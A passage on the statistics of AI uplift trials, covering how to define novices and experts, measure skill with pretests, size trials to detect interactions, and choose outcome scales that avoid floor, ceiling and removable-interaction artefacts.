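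How well the AI does the particular task by itself is a better guide to who gains most than any average over these studies, and researchers can test it cheaply before they recruit anyone. If the AI does the task as well as an expert and users can simply hand in its work, the replacement model applies, and whoever starts lower should gain more. The result from RAND's easiest hacking challenge weakly supports this. Where almost nobody succeeds unaided, as on RAND's harder challenges, an agent that can do the whole task would raise both groups by about the same amount.

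Predicting a larger gain for novices is reasonable for short, self-contained tasks that current AI can nearly do alone, as long as experts start well ahead. For long practical work in which the AI still makes mistakes, the workplace evidence doesn't support predicting a larger gain for either group. A team planning such a trial could still register a prediction based on its own pilot data. Without pilot data, it would do better to register the comparison and say that it doesn't know which group will gain more.

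## Defining participant types before the trial starts

A team can register a comparison between novices and experts without predicting who will gain more, but it has to define who counts as a novice. Before anyone starts work, the team has to decide what to measure, when to measure it, and how to use the measurement in the analysis.

### Credentials, experience or a test

The easiest way to define participant types is by credentials, such as a degree in biology. Researchers can verify a degree, but it only roughly indicates skill at a particular task. For example, a biologist who has spent ten years on computer models may never have cultured cells.

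Zhang and colleagues classified people as novices from the backgrounds they reported. Ten of the 57 novices came mostly from subjects such as English, film and psychology, and the other 47 had a background in science or engineering and could program. The first group did the written questions and the second did the coding tasks, so a difference in uplift between the two groups could come from the tasks instead of the people.

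Another option is to define types by amount of practice, as Hong and colleagues did with their two-week limit. They also scored each participant's reported experience with each of five techniques from 0 to 6, and the average total was below 5 out of 30. This total barely predicted success on the cell task. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher had 1.02 times the odds of success, compared with 1.91 times for one standard deviation on a test of non-verbal reasoning. Experience might have mattered more in a trial where it varied more, but the result is a reason not to assume that reported experience measures ability.

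A scored pretest, in which everyone attempts a short version of the task without AI, comes closest to measuring what most readers mean by skill. It takes time and may teach participants something, though people in both arms would learn equally. It works better for answering questions or breaking into a practice computer than for an eight-week laboratory project, which no short test can represent well. Where a pretest is feasible, it makes sense to recruit by credentials or practice, to include both novices and experts, and then analyse by pretest score.

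### Measuring before random assignment

The team should measure the traits that define participant types before it assigns anyone to an arm. AI access may affect anything measured later, and if it does, the groups in the two arms will no longer contain the same kinds of people.

The clearest example is how much people use the AI during the trial. Suppose AI makes no difference to anyone's score. In each arm, half of the participants are diligent and score 60, and the other half score 40, so both arms average 50. In the AI arm, the diligent half also uses the AI more. Comparing these heavy users with the whole control arm shows a gain of 10 points, and comparing the light users with it shows a loss of 10, but both differences come from diligence. The right comparison for the heavy users would be control participants who would have used the AI heavily if they had had it, but nobody knows who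 they are.

Hong and colleagues counted the tokens (fragments of text) that each participant's AI models generated. They could not calculate an interaction, because the internet arm had no tokens to count. Within the AI arm, people who used more tokens per session were not clearly more likely to succeed at the cell task. Hong and colleagues took this as evidence against a simple link between use and benefit, but the evidence is weak. Participants in difficulty may have asked the AI more questions, which could hide a real benefit, and the confidence interval runs from somewhat lower odds of success to nearly triple the odds for each standard deviation increase in use.

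Measuring a behaviour in both arms doesn't solve the problem if AI can change that behaviour. Hong and colleagues also tested whether the effect of AI depended on how often people searched YouTube, and found no sign that it did. But people with AI made fewer internet searches overall. People who search a lot despite having a chatbot may be quite different from people who search a lot because they have nothing else, so comparing them loses the protection of random assignment.

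*Seven Pervasive Statistical Flaws in Cognitive Training Interventions* criticises a similar practice in brain-training research, responder analysis, which it describes as splitting participants by how much they improved during the training. The equivalent in an uplift trial would be to sort people by their progress in the first week, which AI may already have influenced. Schandelmaier and colleagues warn that their credibility rating, ICEMAN, may not apply to modifiers measured after random assignment.

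Researchers can ask about fixed facts such as age later, although people who have dropped out won't answer. They need a baseline measure of anything that could change. A team interested in AI use could ask beforehand how often people use chatbots, or estimate the effect of use from the effect of access, as the Alibaba researchers did. Measuring early also lets the team randomise novices and experts separately, so that each arm has the same mix.

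### Keeping the whole score

A pretest score can enter the analysis as it stands, through the formula

final score = a + b × AI + c × skill + d × (AI × skill),

where AI is 1 for people with access and 0 for everyone else. The effect of AI on someone is then b + d × skill. The interaction is d, the change in the effect for each extra point of skill.

Many researchers split people at the median into a "low" and a "high" group. Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, accept that grouping can make tables easier to read, but point out that the statistical analysis doesn't need it. If the median is 50, the split puts someone who scores 51 in the same group as someone who scores 90, and in a different group from someone who scores 49 and is practically identical.

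The cost is easy to calculate. If skill follows a bell curve and the effect of AI changes steadily with it, a median split keeps a fraction 2/π, or 64%, of the information about the interaction. A trial of 150 people then does the work of one with about 95. Suppose that final scores vary with a standard deviation of 20 points among equally skilled people in the same arm, and that the effect of AI falls by 8 points for each standard deviation of skill:

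| Analysis of 150 people | Expected difference in effect | Standard error | p-value if the estimate is exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole score | 8 points per standard deviation | 3.3 | 0.014 |
| Median split | 12.8 points between the halves | 6.5 | 0.05 |

Three equal groups would keep 79% of the information and five would keep 90%. In *Categorising continuous variables*, Altman (1991) notes that many statisticians prefer three or more groups to two because they can reveal a trend that isn't a straight line. For instance, AI might help people of middling skill most, and both a median split and the formula above would miss that. Plotting the results by thirds is a useful check. Using two groups loses much less information if a team recruits only first-year students and working virologists, with nobody in between.

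A median split chosen in advance wastes information but does not bias the result, according to *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*. Searching the data for the best split is much worse. *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints* (Altman, 1998) describes studies that tried every observed value of a tumour marker as the cutoff and kept the one with the smallest p-value. This raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 40%, as much as running ten independent tests, and a p-value of 0.002 from such a search is equivalent to about 0.05 from a single split chosen in advance. In one breast-cancer study, correcting for the search raised the p-values for two markers from 0.0224 and 0.0028 to 0.29 and 0.06.

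Those studies tested whether a marker predicted patients' outcomes, but searching for the best cutoff inflates false positives in an interaction test for the same reason. An experience score from 0 to 30 can be split in up to 30 places, and a team that defines experts by years of practice could try one year, then three, then five, and report only the cutoff that gave a significant result.

A cut point is easier to defend if the reason for it comes from outside the data, such as a licence to practise. Such reasons are often missing even from formal plans. *Effect Modification Analyses in Individual Participant Data Meta-Analyses* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined plans to pool participants' data from several medical trials. Of 265 plans with a continuous modifier, 15 called for keeping it continuous throughout, and 72 gave cut points for every such modifier but no reasons for them.

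### Luck in the pretest

A pretest measures luck as well as skill. Suppose that true skill averages 50 with a standard deviation of 8, and that luck on the day has a standard deviation of 6. The reliability of the test is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true skill:

8² ÷ (8² + 6²) = 0.64.

If skill and luck both follow bell curves, people who score 40 on the pretest are on average only 6.4 points below the mean in true skill, and bad luck explains the other 3.6. On a second test of the same difficulty they would average 43.6 without any help. People who score 60 would fall back to 56.4. This is the same regression to the mean that may have distorted the comparisons among consultants and customer-service agents. Now suppose that AI adds exactly 10 points for everyone:

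| Pretest score | Final score, internet only | Final score, internet and AI | Rise since the pretest in the AI arm | Difference between the arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 43.6 | 53.6 | 13.6 | 10 |
| 60 | 56.4 | 66.4 | 6.4 | 10 |

Measuring improvement since the pretest makes AI appear to help weaker participants more than twice as much as stronger ones, which is false. Comparing final scores between arms gives the right answer for both groups, because random assignment puts people who had bad luck on the pretest into both arms, and their recovery raises both arms' scores equally.

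Even when the arms are compared, luck in the pretest usually makes a real interaction look smaller. Suppose instead that AI adds 15 points for people whose true skill is 40 and 5 points for people whose true skill is 60, and that the effect changes steadily in between. The true interaction between those levels is 10 points. But people who score 40 on the pretest have an average true skill of 43.6, so they gain 13.2 points on average, and people who score 60 gain 6.8. The estimated interaction is therefore 6.4 points, which is the true interaction multiplied by the pretest's reliability.

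Researchers who know the reliability can divide the estimated difference by it to recover the 10 points. But this widens the confidence interval in the same proportion, so the evidence for a difference gets no stronger. Doubling the length of the pretest would help, because it would raise the reliability from 0.64 to 0.78. The calculation assumes that the errors are random. If people rate their own experience, and overconfident people also use AI differently, the error could bias the estimate in either direction.

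### Why experts might differ

The trial randomises access to AI but not expertise, so even a perfect pretest can't show why one group gained more. Experts may also differ from novices in age or familiarity with chatbots, or be less motivated by the payment, and any of these could explain the difference in gains.

In *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, Rohrer and Arslan distinguish effect modification from a causal interaction, in which changing the modifier would change the effect. They illustrate the difference with simulated data on 1,000 people, half of whom take a stress-reduction programme. In the simulation, the programme works better for women and neuroticism makes no difference to how well it works, but women are more neurotic on average.

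The first analysis found an interaction of 0.38 between the programme and neuroticism, with a credible interval well above zero. Adding gender as an ordinary control variable hardly changed the estimate (0.33), but also letting the programme's effect vary with gender reduced it to −0.02.

The equivalent mistake in an uplift trial would be to add age to the analysis and conclude that age can't explain the gap between novices and experts. The analysis also needs an AI × age term. Rohrer and Arslan caution that including many such terms makes the estimates unstable, and a small trial can probably support only one or two. It is often better to reduce the differences by design, for example by recruiting novices and experts of similar ages. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training in using AI before random assignment, which should narrow differences in familiarity but is unlikely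 to remove them.

If a sound trial finds that experts gained less than novices, it supports the conclusion that people like those experts gain less from access to AI than people like those novices. That is enough to predict which groups AI will help most, if the groups outside the trial also resemble the participants in other ways. The finding does not show that training a novice would reduce what that novice gains from AI, or that the gap will last. If experts gained less because they were unused to chatbots, the gap could close within a year or two as they learn.

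To test the causal claim directly, a team would have to randomise training as well as AI. It could give a random half of its novices a month of laboratory teaching, then give AI to a random half of the trained novices and a random half of the untrained ones. That would be expensive, and a month of teaching doesn't produce an expert.

### Registering the comparison

A registration should be specific enough for a reader to tell whether the team followed it. Most of the medical plans that Gao and colleagues examined would not meet this standard. Of 336 plans to look for effect modifiers, 12 predicted the direction of any difference. Gao and colleagues also compared 166 published reports with their plans, and the modifiers fully matched in only 32. Many reports left out planned analyses, often without explanation.

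Registration should ideally come before recruitment. Hong and colleagues registered their detailed analysis plan after their trial had begun, but before the analysts learned who had AI. That timing still prevents anyone from choosing modifiers based on the results. The plan covered reasoning, biology experience and AI experience, but not AI use or YouTube searches.

The example below is for an invented trial in which 200 people, from students to working biologists, spend three hours at a computer finding errors in laboratory protocols. A team can write "no prediction" under "direction", but any difference it finds will then be less credible.

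| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Modifier | Skill at finding errors in laboratory protocols without AI |
| Measure | Score from 0 to 100 on a one-hour pretest, which everyone takes before random assignment. We will use the whole score, with no cut points. |
| Direction | AI will help people with lower pretest scores more. In our pilot, the AI alone scored higher than most of the biologists. |
| Scale | Points on the final test, from 0 to 100 |
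| Test | The AI × pretest term in a linear regression that also includes AI access and pretest score, two-sided at the 5% level, with a 95% confidence interval. We will analyse everyone in their assigned arm, whether or not they used the AI. |
| Number of modifiers | One. We will report any other comparison between types of participant as exploratory and state how many we tried. |

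## How many participants a comparison between groups needs

A registered comparison can still miss a real difference in effect between groups (an interaction) if the trial is too small, and most trials recruit only enough people to measure the average effect. Detecting an interaction usually takes several times as many people, because its estimate is noisier and it is often smaller than the average effect.

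### Why an interaction is harder to measure than an average

Suppose a trial has n participants, half novices and half experts, and gives AI to a random half of each group. That makes four cells of n/4 people, and scores within each cell have a standard deviation of σ. The mean score of m people from one cell has a variance (the square of its standard error) of σ²/m, because chance differences average out more in a bigger group. When researchers subtract one mean from another, the two variances add.

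The average effect compares the n/2 people who have AI with the n/2 who don't. Its variance is σ²/(n/2) + σ²/(n/2) = 4σ²/n, so

standard error of the average effect = 2σ/√n.

The interaction combines four means, each from n/4 people. Its variance is 4 × σ²/(n/4) = 16σ²/n, so

standard error of the interaction = 4σ/√n.

The interaction's standard error is therefore twice as large. Halving a standard error takes four times as many participants, so a trial needs four times as many to measure the interaction as precisely as the average effect. The formulas assume four cells of equal size with about the same spread of scores in each. For the Argentine trial of AI assistance, they give a standard error of 0.117, close to the 0.122 the researchers reported.

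Power is the probability that a test reaches statistical significance when an effect of a stated size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which requires a true effect 2.8 standard errors from zero: 1.96 to reach the cutoff, and another 0.84 so that the estimate lands beyond it four times out of five. Call the average effect δ and the interaction rδ, so that r is the interaction divided by the average effect. Then

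- for the average effect, δ = 2.8 × 2σ/√n, so n = (5.6σ/δ)²
- for the interaction, rδ = 2.8 × 4σ/√n, so n = (11.2σ/rδ)².

Dividing the second sample size by the first gives (2/r)². The table applies this multiple to a trial where AI raises scores by 20 points on average and 100 people are enough to detect that increase.

| Claim | Gain for novices and experts | r | Multiple | People needed for the interaction |
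|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices gain 1.7 times as much as experts | 25 and 15 | 0.5 | 16 | 1,600 |
| Novices gain twice as much | 26.7 and 13.3 | 0.67 | 9 | 900 |
| Novices gain three times as much | 30 and 10 | 1 | 4 | 400 |
| Only novices gain | 40 and 0 | 2 | 1 | 100 |

The first row is the best-known result and comes from the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*. One factor of four comes from the doubled standard error and the other from assuming the interaction is half the size of the average effect. If AI helps novices and harms experts, r is above 2, and the interaction is easier to detect than the average effect.

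Planners can easily overlook the multiple. The plan for a fertility trial, *Gonadotropin therapy in idiopathic hypogonadal non-obstructive azoospermia (APHRODITE Groups 3–4)*, sets the sample size to give 80% power for an average effect of 10 percentage points. It then describes the same sample as sufficient to detect a 10-point difference in effect between two groups of patients. That difference is as large as the average effect (r = 1), so the power to detect it is only about 29%, even if the groups are equal in size.

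### What low power does to a significant result

A trial with 80% power to detect the average effect has much less power to detect most interactions. If r = 0.5, the interaction is half as large as the average effect and its standard error is twice as large, so the interaction lies 0.7 standard errors from zero. A test for the interaction reaches significance about 11% of the time.

An estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, but the true difference in this trial is only 0.7 standard errors. Every significant estimate is therefore at least 2.8 times the size of the true difference (1.96 ÷ 0.7 = 2.8), and about 4% of significant estimates point in the wrong direction.

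| r | Power for the interaction | Smallest significant estimate ÷ true interaction | Average significant estimate ÷ true interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11% | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 29% | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 80% | 0.7 | 1.1 |

Statisticians call this exaggeration the winner's curse. Van Zwet and Cator (2020) proved in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* that it always gets worse as power falls, and that when power is below 50%, the 95% confidence intervals of significant results contain the true value less than 95% of the time. For the trial above with r = 0.5, the figure is about 73%, so reporting an interval alongside the estimate does not fix the problem.

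The winner's curse also inflates estimates of average effects. Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, analysed 23,747 results from Cochrane, a large collection of medical reviews. They estimated that the median trial had 13% power for its main effect, and that a result that only just reached significance was typically about 1.7 times the true effect. Estimates of interactions in the same trials would generally have lower power and be more exaggerated.

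For very small interactions, the results are close to noise. If r = 0.2, power is about 6%. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites a simulation by Gelman and John Carlin of a study with that much power, in which significant estimates were 9.7 times too large on average and 24% had the wrong sign. The guide also describes how researchers tend to use the inflated estimate to plan a follow-up trial, which is then far too small and finds nothing. An estimate 3.5 times too large would lead them to recruit about a twelfth of the people they need.

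Low power also raises the share of significant results that are due to chance. If half of the interactions researchers test are real, 94% of the significant results reflect a real interaction when power is 80%, but only about two-thirds do when power is 11%.

### Rules of thumb that seem to disagree

Published advice on sample size ranges from "no more than usual" to "thousands of people", mostly because the writers start from different assumptions. In *Subgroup analyses in randomized trials*, Brookes, Whitely and colleagues (2004) report simulations that agree with the formula. A trial with 80% power to detect the average effect had 29% power to detect an interaction of the same size, and they recommended four times the sample. For interactions smaller than a fifth of the average effect, Brookes and colleagues (2001) had earlier put the multiple at 100 or more.

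Uri Simonsohn's rule, from the blog Data Colada, appears to contradict the table above. Suppose one study has found an effect, and a second tests whether the effect disappears under some other condition. Simonsohn shows that the second study needs at least twice as many people in each cell, and therefore at least four times as many in total, because it has four cells instead of two. But an effect that disappears in one group corresponds to r = 2, for which the table gives a multiple of 1.

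Both are right, because they use different baselines. Simonsohn's baseline is a trial of one group, and the table's is a trial of both groups large enough to detect their average effect. If only novices gain, the average effect is half of the novices' effect, so detecting it already takes four times as many people as a trial of novices alone.

Simonsohn's version is more useful for a team that has already studied novices. If 150 novices were just enough to detect uplift, a study would need about 600 people, 300 novices and 300 experts, to detect the difference between the groups when experts gain nothing. It would need about 1,200 if experts gain 30% as much as novices.

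The largest numbers come from *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* (Sommet and colleagues, 2023), which assumes effects of a size typical in psychology. For 80% power, it recommends 256 people if the effect reverses in the second group, 1,024 if it disappears and 5,575 if it only shrinks, according to the summary in *In Search of the Lost Interaction* (Schweizer and Köppel, 2025). The formula gives almost the same numbers for an effect of 0.35σ in the first group and −0.35σ, zero or 0.20σ in the second. AI can have much larger effects than 0.35σ, so these totals don't carry over directly to uplift trials. An interaction of 0.4σ, about what the Argentine trial found, would need roughly 800 people.

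Few psychologists recruit on this scale. Sommet and colleagues examined 159 recent studies and found a median power of 18% for interactions of typical size. Such low power may be one reason interactions replicate poorly. Schweizer and Köppel cite an analysis of several large replication projects, in which 8 of 41 interactions replicated, compared with 48 of 90 other effects.

### Which interaction to assume

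The main dispute is over which r is reasonable. Gelman defends 0.5 as a starting point because researchers who talk about a treatment's "main effect" probably expect it to be fairly stable across people. When readers objected that nothing guarantees this, he agreed that the reasonable value depends on the application and on whether researchers have one particular interaction in mind or are looking for any they can find. Brookes and colleagues also thought that small interactions were much more likely in practice than ones twice the size of the average effect.

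*Is it really difficult to detect interactions?*, a tutorial from the MRC CBU, a Cambridge neuroscience unit, argues that interactions are often as easy to detect as average effects. Its simulations show equal power, about 35% for each, but they give the two effects equal coefficients in a model that codes each group as roughly +1 or −1. With that coding, equal coefficients mean that the treatment works in one group and does nothing in the other, which is the r = 2 case again. The simulations therefore confirm the formula but don't show how common such interactions are.

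Schweizer and Köppel object to the habit of assuming that interactions are small. A good theory can predict that an effect will reverse, and a fairly small trial can test that. Their point applies to AI assistance, which could help novices while misleading or slowing experts. But a team should have evidence for a reversal before using one to justify a small sample.

In studies of AI, r was about 0.4 between education groups in Argentina, about 1.1 between skill tiers on RAND's easiest hacking challenge, and close to 2 among the customer-service agents whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied. The last two figures are the least reliable, and the customer-service figure compares opposite ends of a workforce. An r of about 1 seems a fair guess for clearly separated novices and experts, and 0.5 or less for finer distinctions.

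A team planning its own trial can decide how large an interaction would have to be to matter, in points of score, and put that into the formula for n instead of guessing r. *Motor control or graded activity exercises for chronic low back pain?* did this, arguing that smaller interactions would not be clinically important. *Design considerations in a clinical trial of a cognitive behavioural intervention*, the plan for another back-pain trial, instead kept the original sample size by assuming interactions about twice the size of the main effect, and treated any findings as hypotheses for later research. Treating them that way is honest, but the trial still has little chance of detecting smaller interactions.

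### A trial of 100 people

With 100 participants split into four cells of 25, each cell's mean has a standard error of σ/√25 = 0.2σ. The interaction combines all four means, so its standard error is √(4 × 0.04σ²) = 0.4σ. An estimate has to exceed about 0.78σ to be significant, and the trial has 80% power only if the true interaction is at least about 1.1σ. Psychologists conventionally call a difference of 0.8σ between two groups large.

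In the invented trial from the start, novices gain 25 points and experts gain 10. If σ is 20 points, the average effect is 17.5 points with a standard error of 4, so the trial is almost certain to detect it (99% power). The interaction is 15 points with a standard error of 8, which gives 47% power, so the trial is slightly more likely than not to miss the difference even though novices gain two and a half times as much. If the trial does detect the difference, the estimate will be at least 15.7 points and about 22 on average. Reaching 80% power for the interaction would take about 220 people.

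Van Zwet and Cator recommend correcting for exaggeration by shrinking the estimate towards zero. If earlier research suggests that interactions on this kind of task vary around zero with a standard deviation of τ, the shrunken estimate is the original multiplied by τ²/(τ² + SE²). With τ = 10 points and a standard error of 8, the multiplier is 100/164, or 0.61, and an estimate of 22 points becomes about 13. Few uplift trials exist from which to estimate τ, so the team should show how the shrunken estimate changes with other values of τ.

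OpenAI ran a trial of this size, described in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). It recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students, and gave a random half of each group access to GPT-4 for written tasks about biological threats. Accuracy on a 10-point scale rose by 0.88 points among experts and 0.25 among students, but neither gain was statistically significant.

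Experts appear to have gained three and a half times as much as students, a difference of only 0.63 points. If scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, for example, the 95% confidence interval for that difference would run from −0.9 to 2.2, so students could have gained more. The experts also used a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions without refusing, so even a precise estimate could not have separated the effect of expertise from the effect of the model. OpenAI acknowledged that its trial could detect only very large effects and declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing the two groups.

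*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI safety evaluations, asks for this kind of openness about what an uplift study has the statistical power to show. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study from Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues instead that pursuing statistical power makes no sense for uplift studies, and that researchers should collect detailed descriptions of how people use AI and where they go wrong. These descriptions can explain why a novice failed or suggest a safeguard, but they are a poor basis for claiming that one group gains more than another.

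### Getting more precision from the same people

A team that can't recruit more people can still choose a better design. The table shows what several designs achieve with 100 participants, where σ is the standard deviation of scores on a single task.

| Design | Standard error of the interaction | Interaction detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 50 novices and 50 experts, one task each | 0.40σ | 1.12σ |
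| 80 novices and 20 experts, one task each | 0.50σ | 1.40σ |
| Equal groups, adjusting for a pretest that correlates 0.5 with the final score | 0.35σ | 0.97σ |
| Equal groups, averaging five tasks that correlate 0.3 with each other | 0.27σ | 0.74σ |
| Equal groups, everyone doing one task with AI and one without, correlation 0.5 | 0.20σ | 0.56σ |

If a share p of the participants are experts, the standard error is 2σ/√(np(1 − p)), which is smallest when p is one half. *Utilising high-dimensional data in randomised clinical trials* (2023) derives the corresponding multiple for r = 1, which is 1/(p(1 − p)). It rises from 4 for equal groups to 6.25 when a fifth are experts and about 11 when a tenth are. Groups are often very uneven in trials that weren't designed to compare them. In the laboratory trial, 84% of the 153 participants scored 10 or less on the 30-point experience survey that Hong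 and colleagues used. Comparing them with the other 16% is about as precise as comparing equal groups in a trial of 82 people.

Equal groups are best for a fixed total, but experts are usually harder to find. A team that can recruit only 20 experts should still recruit more than 20 novices. Going from 20 to 80 novices cuts the standard error from 0.63σ to 0.50σ. Adding more novices after that helps little, since even an unlimited number would only reduce it to 0.45σ.

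**Extremes of skill.** Recruiting very weak and very strong participants increases the difference in AI's effect between the two groups. In the earlier example of a median split, this difference was about 13 points, which a trial of 100 people has 36% power to detect. Recruiting only from the top and bottom quarters raises the difference to about 20 points and the power to 72%.

The team would have to test about 200 people to find those 100. It would also learn nothing about people of intermediate skill, who might gain most, and the average effect it measured would not describe the wider population. The result would support a claim only about the two extremes, so the 20-point difference may not be typical of novices and experts in general.

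Adjusting for a pretest score removes the variation in final scores that the pretest predicts. If the two scores correlate at ρ within each cell of the design, the number of participants needed is multiplied by 1 − ρ². A correlation of 0.5 reduces the number by a quarter, and 0.7 reduces it by about half. But the pretest has to resemble the task. In the laboratory trial, reported experience barely predicted success on the cell task, so adjusting for it would have gained almost nothing. Adjustment also helps less when the pretest already defines the groups, because people within each group have similar scores.

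**Giving each person several tasks** makes their average score less variable, because some of the luck in each task cancels out. If scores on a single task have variance σ² and scores on different tasks correlate at ρ, the average over k tasks has variance σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k). With ρ = 0.3, five tasks cut the variance to 44% of its single-task value, but no number of tasks can cut it below 30%, because some people are better than others at all of them.

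For the same reason, an analysis that treats 100 people doing five tasks each as 500 people would underestimate the standard error by a third and produce false positives about 19% of the time instead of 5%. This problem is worst when a few people do many tasks. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, ten novices answered all of the written question sets over two months. Ten people provide only limited evidence about how novices differ from one another, however many questions they answer.

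Having each person work both with and without AI reduces the number of participants needed the most, because each person serves as their own comparison. In the last row of the table, this design needs 100 people instead of 400. Sommet and colleagues found that similar designs raised power by 75% in their simulations. The team needs two different tasks of similar difficulty, and has to randomise which one each person does with AI and which comes first. People who use AI first may remember what they learned from it when they work without it, which would make AI look less useful. The design can work for questions or short hacking challenges, but not for eight weeks of learning to grow cells, because participants would no longer be novices when they started the second task.

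A team that has registered a prediction about which group will gain more can use a one-sided test, which checks only for a difference in that direction. This reduces the number of people needed by about a fifth, but the team cannot then claim the opposite result, however large it is. A one-sided test is therefore a poor choice for tasks where there are good arguments for either group gaining more.

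## Choosing an outcome scale that does not create the difference

Even a trial large enough to measure an interaction precisely may not show who gained more, because the answer can depend on how researchers express the gain. Suppose AI raises novices' success rate on a task from 5% to 17% and experts' from 40% to 72%.

| Measure of the gain | Novices | Experts | Who gains more |
|---|---|---|---|
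| Difference in success rates | 12 points | 32 points | Experts |
| Ratio of success rates | 3.4 | 1.8 | Novices |
| Ratio of failure rates | 0.87 | 0.47 | Experts |
| Odds ratio | 3.9 | 3.9 | Neither |

The third row shows failures instead of successes. AI cuts novices' failure rate by 13% (from 95% to 83%) and experts' by 53% (from 60% to 28%). The odds in the last row are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Novices' odds go from 5/95 to 17/83, and the odds ratio is the second odds divided by the first.

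Every row describes the same results correctly, and the disagreement between rows is not due to chance. The claim "AI helps experts more" is therefore incomplete without a stated scale.

### Which differences survive a change of scale

Psychologists met this problem in memory experiments. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagines people recalling material after 5 or 20 seconds, under two conditions. Recall drops further in one condition, so a researcher concludes that people forget faster in it. But the experiment measures the chance of a correct answer, and forgetting is a loss of information from memory. Loftus drew four curves that could link information to correct answers, all with more information giving more correct answers. Two support the researcher's conclusion, one makes forgetting equally fast in both conditions, and one makes it slower in the condition where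 recall dropped further.

Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) give an everyday example in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*. On a 100 km journey, speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but the same 10 km/h increase from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14.

An interaction is removable if rescaling the outcome can make it disappear without changing anyone's ranking. In the invented trial introduced earlier, novices go from 20 to 45 points and experts from 60 to 70. Suppose a second marker gives less credit for easy work, so that scores of 20, 45, 60 and 70 become 10, 20, 30 and 40. The ranking is the same, but both groups now gain 10 points. A third marker who turned the 70 into 50 instead would find that experts gained more, and the scores alone can't show which marker is right.

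Now suppose novices go from 20 to 75 while experts still go from 60 to 70. Novices start below experts and finish above them, so they gain more on any scale that keeps scores in the same order. This is a crossover. In the other kind of crossover, AI helps one group and harms the other. Changing the scale can't remove that difference either, because it can't turn a gain into a loss or a loss into a gain.

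To look for crossovers, a team should plot the four averages twice. The first plot has the two arms along the horizontal axis and a line for each group. The second has the two groups along the axis and a line for each arm.

| Novices | Experts | Lines for the groups | Lines for the arms | Removable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 → 45 | 60 → 70 | Don't cross | Don't cross | Yes |
| 20 → 75 | 60 → 70 | Cross | Don't cross | No |
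| 20 → 45 | 60 → 55 | Don't cross | Cross | No |
| 20 → 70 | 60 → 70 | Touch | Don't cross | Borderline |

One plot is not enough, because either kind of crossover can appear in one plot but not the other. Loftus counted touching lines as a crossover. Wagenmakers and colleagues prefer to call them borderline, because touching requires two averages to be exactly equal, and a non-significant difference doesn't establish that. An apparent crossing can also be due to chance. Apart from these caveats, the rule is exact for success rates. For average scores, the team should rescale each person's score and then average again, because rescaling can remove a narrow crossover between groups with widely spread scores.

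*Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) shows that an interaction is always ambiguous in this way if it is smaller than both main effects, which here are those of AI and expertise. A crossover requires an interaction, measured in points, that is more than twice the average effect of AI or more than twice the average gap between the groups.

The Argentine trial of AI assistance meets neither condition, so its interaction is removable in principle. AI narrowed the gap between education groups from 0.548 to 0.140 standard deviations. That narrowing would disappear only if a point near the top of the scale were worth about four times as much as a point near the bottom. Some participants were close to full marks, so modestly stretching the top of the scale is plausible, but a fourfold stretch is hard to defend. Working out how much stretching would remove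 an interaction is often more informative than labelling it removable.

Few researchers check whether an interaction depends on the outcome scale. Wagenmakers and colleagues classified 66 significant interactions from the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging* and found four crossovers, 42 borderline cases and 20 that were removable, meaning that a change of scale could eliminate them. They also showed made-up results to 100 people, mostly psychology students and academics, and only four recognised the removable interaction.

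A removable interaction can still be true of the outcome as measured. Wagenmakers and colleagues do not object to statements about that outcome, so a team can report that novices gained 25 points on a test and experts gained 10. The team would be mistaken to conclude that AI added more to novices' skill, because the points measure skill only indirectly.

Researchers can sometimes avoid the ambiguity by matching the groups' starting points, as Wagenmakers and colleagues suggest for studies of forgetting. In an uplift trial, experts could get a harder version of the task, chosen so that both groups succeed about 30% of the time without AI. Whichever group then does better with AI has gained more on every scale. But AI may be better at one version than the other, and the difference would then come from the tasks rather than the people.

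### Floors and ceilings in rubrics

Many uplift trials score work with a rubric, a list of steps or features that earn points. A ceiling on scores, which was a concern in the Argentine trial, can make novices seem to gain more than experts. A floor, where everyone gets zero, can make experts seem to gain more.

Suppose a protocol has 20 steps that people complete in order, and AI gets everyone six steps further. Novices go from 2 steps to 8, and experts from 12 to 18.

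| Steps that earn a point | Novices' score | Experts' score | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | 2 → 8 | 12 → 18 | Equal gains |
| 1 to 14 | 2 → 8 | 12 → 14 | Novices gain three times as much |
| 9 to 20 | 0 → 0 | 4 → 10 | Only experts gain |

With the last rubric, AI seems to have no effect on novices, although it quadrupled the number of steps they completed. The lines for the two arms meet at zero, so the interaction would be safe to interpret under Loftus's rule. Garcia-Marques and colleagues warn against trusting such a pattern when a floor or ceiling could have produced it.

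Floors and ceilings can also hide a real difference. If AI had moved novices by only two steps and experts by six, the rubric for steps 1 to 14 would have given both groups a gain of two.

Floor effects occur in real trials. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, both arms scored zero on one of the coding tasks. This shows that the task was too hard for those novices even with AI, but AI may still have brought them closer to a solution.

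A pilot can prevent much of this if the team uses it to find tasks on which few novices score zero without AI and few experts get full marks with it. If no single task suits both groups, a rubric with many steps of varied difficulty is the next best option. The report should give the share of people with the minimum and maximum scores in each group and arm, because an average can hide them. An average of 5 out of 100 could mean that everyone scored 5, or that 95% scored zero and the rest scored 100.

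### When participants hand in the AI's answer

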